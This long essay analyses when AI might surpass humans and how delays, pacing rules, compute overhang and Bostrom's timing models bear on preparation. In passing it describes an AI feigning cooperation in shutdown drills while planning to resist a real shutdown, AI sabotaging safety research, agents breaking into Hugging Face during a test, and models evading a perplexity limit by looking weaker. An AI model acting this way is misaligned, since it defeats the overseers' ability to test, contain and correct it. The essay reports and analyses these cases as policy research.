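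People might also keep some senior jobs for a while. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* compares a new superintelligence to an exceptionally bright graduate who lacks the experience, relationships and trust needed to run a large company. Ord thinks the AI could take from six months to 20 years to catch up, depending on the job. Many copies of an AI can pool what they learn, but they can't learn from a financial crisis that hasn't happened yet. This lag would protect a chief executive's job better than a computer network's security, because an AI doesn't need a reputation to break into a network.

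The longest-lasting form of influence would come from commitments that AI enforces. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how a dominant government could make a constitution last indefinitely. It would train an AI to understand and enforce the constitution, and give that AI authority over the machines that do police and military work. It would store copies of the AI in several places and periodically load an original to check that later versions still had the same aims. Two countries could make a treaty permanent in the same way if each could verify that the other's military AI obeyed the treaty.

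The decisive commitment could come well before any of this technology exists. MacAskill imagines a world government that can probably stay in power for ten years, uses them to secure the next 20, and uses those to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how fast the risk falls. Suppose the government has a 90% chance of surviving the first ten years, 95% for the next 20, 97.5% for the next 40, and so on. The chance that it lasts forever is

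0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 81%.

If the chance instead stayed at 90% in every period, the government would have less than a 50% chance of lasting 1,300 years, and it would certainly fall eventually.

On this reasoning, people who die before AI surpasses humans could still influence the world afterwards. MacAskill thinks the founders of the United States may turn out to be an example. The liberal values they wrote into the Constitution have survived in recognisable form for more than two centuries. If the United States leads in AI and builds those values into institutions that AI enforces, choices made in the 1780s could shape the distant future.

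The economist Robin Hanson had doubted an earlier version of this argument, from MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson points out that immortality does not keep anyone's values the same. The values of cities, firms and clubs change a great deal, even though these groups can outlive their members. Software can also last indefinitely, but it stops working properly as everything around it changes. Immortality doesn't help anyone take over the world either, because immortal beings can compete with one another as mortal ones do.

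MacAskill's later proposal answers part of this, because a government could restore a stored AI and ask it whether the government had changed too much, which no city can do with its founders. The stored copy would still have to rule on situations its makers had never imagined, and its rulings might drift far from what they would have wanted. So AI could plausibly keep a set of values in force for centuries, which is long enough to matter to people alive when AI surpasses people, but it is much less certain that it could do so forever.

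A constitution that nobody can change preserves its authors' influence by taking influence away from everyone born later. In his book, MacAskill recommends making permanent only what keeps other choices open, such as free speech and a variety of competing values. Hanson objects that any central power strong enough to protect that variety could also end it, a risk he says MacAskill had not considered. This objection is serious for a world government but weaker against a treaty between several powers that can check one another.

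### Control by a few people

If AI systems obey people, much depends on which people they obey. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country. If AI surpassed the best experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, the plotters would no longer need the help of soldiers and officials who might refuse. The most likely plotters are heads of leading AI companies, heads of state and military officials, and even an established democracy would be vulnerable.

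An intelligence explosion would make a small lead matter much more. As *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* explains, a company that is a year behind stays about a year behind while progress is steady, but it can fall many years' worth of progress behind once progress accelerates. Suppose two companies follow the growth equation with *q* = 2 and *k* = 1, and one starts a month after the other. Six months after the leader starts, its AI is 17% more capable than the follower's. When the leader's AI is 100 times as capable as the best people, the follower's is about 11 times as capable as them, a roughly ninefold gap. With *q* = 1, the leader's AI would stay about 9% more capable than the follower's throughout.

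The number of people who share control also depends on which feedback loop drives the explosion. Forethought expects an explosion driven by software alone to happen first in the United States and to concentrate power among the owners of AI chips and algorithms. If progress also required better chips, the foreign companies that help make them would share that power. If it required new factories too, power would spread across much of industry, and the explosion would be more likely to involve China and the Gulf states. The slower kinds of explosion would therefore leave more people with influence and more time to use it.

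In the extreme case, a handful of people would have more influence than any emperor had and everyone else would have almost none, though average human influence would not have fallen. The claim that people must act before AI surpasses them or lose their influence may therefore be true for almost everyone except those who own the data centres.

Some people in the industry expect AI to rule without taking instructions from anyone. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) reports a conversation with an employee of a large AI company who expected humanity to end up permanently ruled by a kindly superintelligence, and thought this was at least better than everyone dying. After three weeks in San Francisco, Teslo had already found such views common. Even if a kindly AI gave people long, comfortable lives, they would have influence only if choosing differently would lead to a different result. They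 would keep their influence if the AI asked what they wanted and acted on the answer, but not if it gave them whatever it judged best, even if they were delighted with it.

### Whether anyone would recognise the crossing

In November 2026, Mowshowitz complained that people who discuss AI "timelines" are often talking about different things. He lists the time until

1. AI has some stated set of abilities;
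2. AI has some stated effect on the physical world;
3. human decisions can no longer change how things turn out;
4. AI has taken over AI research and people are out of the loop;
5. AI is visibly in charge;
6. everyone is dead.

Mowshowitz thinks there are good reasons to care about all six. Some are much easier to observe than others. Everyone would notice when AI was visibly in charge, but by then it would probably be too late to do much about it. Researchers inside a company could tell roughly when AI had taken over their work. Nobody can observe the point of no return directly, because it depends on what would have happened if people had acted differently.

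Even the dates people can observe may be blurred. In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026), Ord compares human-level AI to a cloud on a mountainside. From the valley, hikers can see the cloud clearly and plan to rope themselves together inside it. As they climb, the haze thickens and thins so gradually that they can't say at which step they entered or left, though the cloud was real and the ropes were a good idea. Ord notes that a February article in *Nature* had already argued that existing AI counted as artificial general intelligence. He disagreed but thought the question was debatable.

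The companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draws a more alarming conclusion in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* The page argues that there is a strong chance nobody will know when dangerous AI is coming until it is too late for countries to act together. When the physicist Leo Szilard warned the US government about atomic weapons in 1939, he could not have said that the first one would be ready in six years. Wilbur Wright once despaired that powered flight was a thousand years away, but he flew two years later. Forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI in 2049 when asked in 2021, but by 2022 they expected it in 2037, and by 2023 in 2033.

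These examples are good evidence that people can't predict the date, but they don't show whether people would recognise the crossing when it happened. Szilard's own subject is a better test of that. In December 1942, physicists in Chicago started the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction and could tell from their instruments when it began. The public didn't find out until August 1945. People inside an AI company might likewise know that a threshold had been crossed while governments and voters did not.

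But AI research has no instrument as good as the ones in Chicago. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled was very uncertain, and it came about a year after the models had begun to improve faster. If progress is already twice as fast, two years' worth of progress at the old pace would happen during a year's delay in confirming it. So the claim that nobody will know is probably too strong if it includes the company's own researchers, but it is quite plausible about everyone who would have to agree on a treaty.

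### Acting on a date that nobody can observe

Anyone who plans to act when AI surpasses people will act late, or will still be arguing about whether it has happened, because people will recognise the date only afterwards. Forethought's essay compares a minister who waits for certainty, or picks the most convenient forecast, to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

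The date is still useful for planning, as long as people treat it as a range. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast for AI as good as the best experts at virtually all cognitive work implied a 28% chance that it would arrive during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after, and 24% later. Under that forecast, a plan that worked only if the AI arrived in the most likely term would have had a 65% chance of failing. Ord's range was wider, with an even chance of transformative AI by 2038 and an 80% interval from three years to a hundred. Forecasts have since moved earlier, but Mowshowitz's advice after that change is similar. He considers a plan bad if it assumes that the crucial events can't happen in 2027, or if it fails when they don't happen that year.

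Some decisions hardly depend on the date. Suppose a five-year project would do ten times as much good as a one-year project, but only if it finishes before AI transforms the world. If there is a one-in-five chance that AI comes first, which was roughly Ord's estimate in March, the longer project is worth eight times as much as the shorter one. Even if the chance is four in five, it is still worth twice as much. But if the longer project would do only three times as much good, it is worth 2.4 times as much in the first case and 0.6 times as much in the second, so the better choice depends on the forecast. The calculation assumes that the one-year project will certainly finish in time, which is no longer a safe assumption.

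People can also check whether a particular action still works. A company can practise shutting down all its AI agents, and a government can test whether its inspectors still understand what they are inspecting. If a shutdown took an hour last year and takes a week now, people are losing influence over that company's AI, whether or not it has surpassed them at research. A failed drill is better evidence than a successful one, though, because an AI that planned to resist a real shutdown might cooperate with a practice one.

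## Whether the date matters more than speed, preparation and delay

The fourth premise of the timing argument is that no other variable matters as much as the crossing date. In the growth equation, however, how fast AI improves depends on how capable it already is, not on the date, which is a reason to doubt the premise. Suppose *q* is 2 and *k* is 1. If AI matches the best human researchers at the start of January 2028, it is a hundred times as capable as they are by the end of that year. If it matches them a year later, the hundredfold gap also opens a year later, so people have about twelve months to respond in either case.

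Delaying the date when AI surpasses people therefore helps only if something else changes in the meantime. In an extra year, governments could pass a law and researchers could learn to detect hidden goals in AI systems. Or they might do neither, while companies build data centres that make the eventual takeoff faster.

### Preparing before and after the crossing

A toy model can compare a year before the crossing with a year after it. It is only an illustration, with no measurements behind it. Let *T* be the number of years from now until the crossing, *W* the length of the window after it in years, and *m* how much faster people prepare once AI as good as the best researchers can help them. Then

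total preparation = *T* + *mW*,

counted in years of work at today's pace. If the crossing is two years away and the window lasts one year, the totals are:

| Case | *T* | *W* | Total if *m* = 5 | Total if *m* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 1 | 7 | 2.1 |
| Crossing a year later | 3 | 1 | 8 | 3.1 |
| Window a year longer | 2 | 2 | 12 | 2.2 |
| All AI progress at half speed | 4 | 2 | 14 | 4.2 |

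Another year of window adds *m* times as much preparation as another year before the crossing. The two add the same amount when *m* is 1, and the year of window adds five times as much when *m* is 5. If *m* is near 0, perhaps because people can't check the AI's work, the date matters much more than the length of the window.

Comparing a year added to the window with a year's delay in the crossing can mislead, though, because it may be impossible to lengthen a one-month window by a year. At *m* = 5, doubling that window to two months would add only five months of preparation, while postponing the crossing by a year would add twelve. In a very fast takeoff, changing the date could therefore be more useful than lengthening the window, even if AI helps a great deal with preparation.

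The model treats all kinds of preparation as interchangeable, although even excellent papers on AI safety can't replace a treaty. It leaves out the harm AI might do during the window and assumes that people use all the time they have. It also assumes that AI starts helping people prepare only at the crossing and that this help stays constant, whereas AI already helps and might later become too hard to check. If AI systems sabotaged safety research, *m* would be negative, and a longer window would leave people worse prepared.

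An extra year to prepare may be worth much more now than it was a few years ago. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good idea of how to use the extra time. Models then could hardly act as agents or deceive anyone, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models do both, and he believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

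If he is right, the crossing date alone doesn't determine how well prepared people will be. A one-year pause in 2023 or 2027 would postpone the crossing equally, but the first would have given researchers another year with GPT-4, while the second would give them another year with models they could learn far more from. The argument is weaker for laws and treaties, because a parliament could have used an extra year in 2023 about as well as it could use one now.

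### Compute overhang

Delaying the point when AI matches the best researchers might not simply shift the curve later, mainly because of computing power. If chips keep accumulating during the delay, AI will have more of them when it reaches that point, and the takeoff will be faster. A stock of computing power large enough to scale up a new AI method at once is called a compute overhang.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made this argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023. He thought it would be safest for AI to reach human level soon and then improve slowly, and that an early date made a slow takeoff more likely because the overhang would be smaller.

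The effect could be large. If the stock of chips triples every year and the speed of AI research at the crossing, *k*, rises with the square root of the stock, then delaying the crossing by a year raises *k* from 1 to 1.73. With *q* = 2, the window shrinks from about twelve months to seven. In the toy model with *m* = 5, people gain twelve months before the crossing and lose five months after it. Those five are worth 25 of the earlier months, so people end up 13 months worse off. Under these assumptions, the delay helps only if *m* is below about 2.4.

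The chips did accumulate. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the supply grows roughly threefold a year, which would make the stock more than sixty times as large in December 2026 as when Altman wrote. An AI that had matched the best researchers in 2023 would have had far less hardware to run on, though nobody could have trained it with so little.

But Altman's argument assumes that the stock of chips grows regardless of progress in AI. Companies bought the chips because AI was improving and customers were paying for it. A company that buys chips so that AI surpasses people early adds to the overhang it hoped to avoid. OpenAI was among the most eager buyers. In January 2025 it and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years.

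Hurrying now would not avoid it either. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, an essay from August 2026, quotes the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who thinks the recent leaps in AI ability came mostly from longer training on older clusters of chips. Clusters many times more powerful were about to come into use.

The overhang argument is more useful for deciding how to delay than whether to. A ban on large training runs would let companies stockpile chips to use when it ended, but a limit on how many chips they may own would not. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) warns that blocking training would create a similar "algorithmic overhang", because researchers would keep finding better methods and then apply them all at once. She proposes letting training continue but barring companies from using a new model internally, except for safety tests, until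 a fixed number of days after they register it with an auditor.

### The size of the lead

A company that delays alone can postpone the date when AI first surpasses people by no more than its lead over the next company. If the leader is three months ahead and waits a year, that date comes only three months later, at another company that may be less careful.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. So a slowdown by every American company could gain at most about a year before Chinese developers caught up, unless they slowed down too.

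Fist and Khan recommend extending the American lead to give the United States more time to manage automated research. One reader objected that this might speed up the work they want to slow down. In the toy model, if American companies reach the crossing six months sooner and then spend those six months on caution, they lose half a year of *T* and gain half a year of *W*. This is a good exchange if *m* is above 1 and they really do stop, and a bad one otherwise.

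Slowing competitors extends a country's lead without bringing forward the date when AI surpasses people. This is one reason Amodei wants to keep American controls on chip exports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the United States' present lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. There is more disagreement about how long precautions have to last. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any lead over China, and so would probably require an agreement with China.

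### Bostrom's optimal timing

All this assumes that delay is good if people use it well. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that delay also has a downside, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might be able to cure their diseases and reverse ageing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He asks what timing would be best for people alive today, leaving aside future generations and more exotic questions such as whether digital minds matter morally.

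His first model has only two options, launching superintelligence now or never. People have about 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, they would have about 1,400. Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching then lengthens the average life if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. That figure depends on a cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

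Bostrom then considers delaying the launch while safety research reduces the risk. If people have 40 years left to live on average, about 2.5% of them die in each year of waiting, so another year is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a successful launch by more than 2.5%. If a launch today would carry a 50% risk and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, a simplified calculation that counts only deaths gives a best delay of about nine years, when the risk has fallen to 19%. If research halved the risk every year, the best delay would be about four years. If it removed only 1% of the risk each year, the best delay would be zero, because the deaths during each year of waiting would outweigh the improvement in the odds.

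Bostrom's results follow this pattern. Most of the optimal delays are shorter than ten years, and the longest come at moderately slow rates of safety progress. Never launching is best only if the risk is extremely high and research hardly reduces it. Accounting for risk aversion lengthens the delays somewhat, since few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. The old and the sick should want an earlier launch than the young and healthy.

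Bostrom's third model bears most directly on the crossing date, because it separates the time until AI is ready to launch from any pause afterwards. Until AI is ready, safety researchers can study only weaker systems. Once they have the actual system, he expects their progress to be very rapid for some weeks or months and fast for about another year, until they have solved the easier problems. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the system quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely.

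In the toy model's terms, *m* is high just after AI is ready and then falls. Bostrom also thinks a small change in the length of the pause probably matters more than an equal change in the date when AI is ready, which depends largely on competition and technical difficulty. If so, the fourth premise is false even for someone who cares only about people alive today.

Bostrom doesn't recommend fixing the length of the pause in advance. In another version of the model, researchers test the system repeatedly, and a system with an 80% risk of catastrophe fails a test four times in five. The best policy in that version is to launch early after a run of passes and keep working after failures. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

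The most obvious objection to Bostrom's ethical standpoint is that it gives no weight to people who don't exist yet. If they count, the main danger of waiting is that civilisation might destroy itself in some other way first, rather than that individuals die. If the chance of that destruction is 0.1% a year, the best delay rises from nine years to nearly forty in the example with a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year. Bostrom acknowledges that extinction risk would become central on this view, and his 2003 work showed that even very long delays could then be best.

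Someone who cares only about living people can object too. A heart patient chooses whether to have an operation, but a company that launched superintelligence would put eight billion people at risk, most of whom had not agreed to it. Many of them may also care about more than their own lifespan. A calculation of average life expectancy doesn't distinguish between everyone dying at once and the same number of deaths spread over several decades, but people's children, languages and life's work would survive only in the second case.

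Bostrom's models also leave out human influence. They would count 1,400 comfortable years under an AI that ignored people's choices as a complete success.

Bostrom's plan is also hard to carry out. To hold a finished system back for a year, a company needs a lead of about a year or an agreement with its competitors. It must also keep the system contained during that time, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had decided to release them. Bostrom warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

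### Anthropic's delay and the 14-day rule

Anthropic has begun to experiment with delays much shorter than Bostrom's. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining (learning from a huge body of text) from November to January. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the start could come later still. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says that the delay will last at least six weeks and that the company wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. No incident prompted the decision.

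Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). For legislation, he proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

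These measures are less similar than they sound. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff can keep looking for better algorithms, running smaller experiments and improving existing models during the delay. When pretraining starts in January, they can use what they have found since November, so the model should be better than one started in November.

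The delay can still serve its stated purpose. If better security measures take six weeks to install, Anthropic can finish installing them before there is a new model to steal. But other companies and governments gain only a few days to prepare for what AI will be able to do.

A waiting period before researchers can use each new model slows the feedback loop. Suppose a new model would make research 20% faster than the old one does. During a 14-day wait, researchers using the old model do work that would have taken 11.7 days with the new one, so they lose 2.3 days. One such loss is trivial, but it recurs with every new model and grows if the models improve in larger steps.

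Lifland estimates that if Anthropic's rule applied throughout takeoff, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, the estimates are about two months for the first and three and a half to five months for the second. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126. All these estimates depend on one group's model and have wide margins of error.

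A wait of 60 to 90 days delays the later milestone more than the earlier one, and this pattern is more interesting than the exact numbers. The wait adds about two months before AI surpasses people at AI research, and roughly another one and a half to three months between that crossing and the wider one. If people lose control at the wider crossing and *m* is 5, the whole change is worth between nine and a half and 17 months of preparation in the toy model, compared with two months if only the first crossing date is considered.

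Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks the offer is absurdly small. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) now thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that a runaway would take six more generations of Claude. Six waits of 14 days would then delay it by at most twelve weeks, since research continues during each wait.

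A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders can't tell from the announcement whether that happened. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick after such a public statement. An evaluator with access to the company's training schedule would be a better safeguard.

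### The case for and against pacing

"Pacing" means keeping AI progress from accelerating beyond a chosen speed, whereas a pause would stop it. *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Daniel Eth, who compares pausing to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to declining to attach a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 miles an hour to 10,000. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who signed the employees' letter of July 2026, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a speed still much faster than today's.

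The letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks only for the ability to slow down. Its signatories say society may need the option to buy time, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Fist and Khan add that governments without a plan may adopt a crude one after a frightening event, and cite a proposed ban on AI data centres as an example. Under their plan, companies would move staff and chips from the riskiest research to safety work and useful products, so limiting automated research need not slow innovation in general.

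Hammond argues that new models until recently came three to six months apart because people had to do the work, and that these gaps were a buffer that gave testers and software companies time to catch up. If AI ran the whole process, he expects at least one improvement a day as large as the step from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6. By the time a two-week safety test finished, the model it tested would be at least 14 such improvements behind. His forecast is extreme, and the time needed for training runs might be enough to prevent it, but even if new models came every two weeks, a three-week test would end after the next model had arrived.

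Opponents of a slowdown tend to argue that countries can't coordinate, that the benefits of AI are too great to postpone, or that AI won't become powerful enough to require a slowdown. The last two arguments are in tension, so few people can hold both. The benefits are a stronger objection to a long pause than to pacing, because drug trials and factory construction would take years even if AI research went at full speed. Some also worry that whoever controls the pace of AI would gain great power over everyone else.

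Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts pacing but calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, because he believes that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and that companies can build it safely. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing the race. Much of this disagreement is about how long safety research will take. Lifland does not believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, and if he is right, Amodei's extra year or two would not be enough.

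Any limit on the speed of AI development also requires a way to measure progress. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. Companies would agree not to train a model below a certain perplexity until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's figures, but pointed out that the measure does not account for reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its models became much more capable.

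A company could also cheat a limit on pre-training perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter "Z". Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was. They consider a perplexity limit worthwhile but less effective than other proposals. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research, which would also slow the work that continues between training runs.

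A measure helps only if someone is willing to adopt it first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that people in the industry increasingly agree that a slowdown may be necessary and that no company can risk slowing down alone. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, denies that this is a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks the situation is so dangerous that a company should stop even if the others don't, and that if one company stops, it becomes easier for the rest to follow.

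Whether he is right depends on the size of the danger and on how likely others are to follow. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post imagines a company that gives the transition an 80% chance of going well if it leads and 60% if a competitor does. Suppose the chance would be 95% if everyone stopped. Stopping first is then the better choice only if the others are at least 57% likely to follow. If the chance with the company leading were only 65%, a 14% likelihood that the others would follow would be enough. Competitors would be more likely to follow a company that stopped if they could check that it had. Amodei wants every frontier company to admit outside evaluators with nearly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun to do so.
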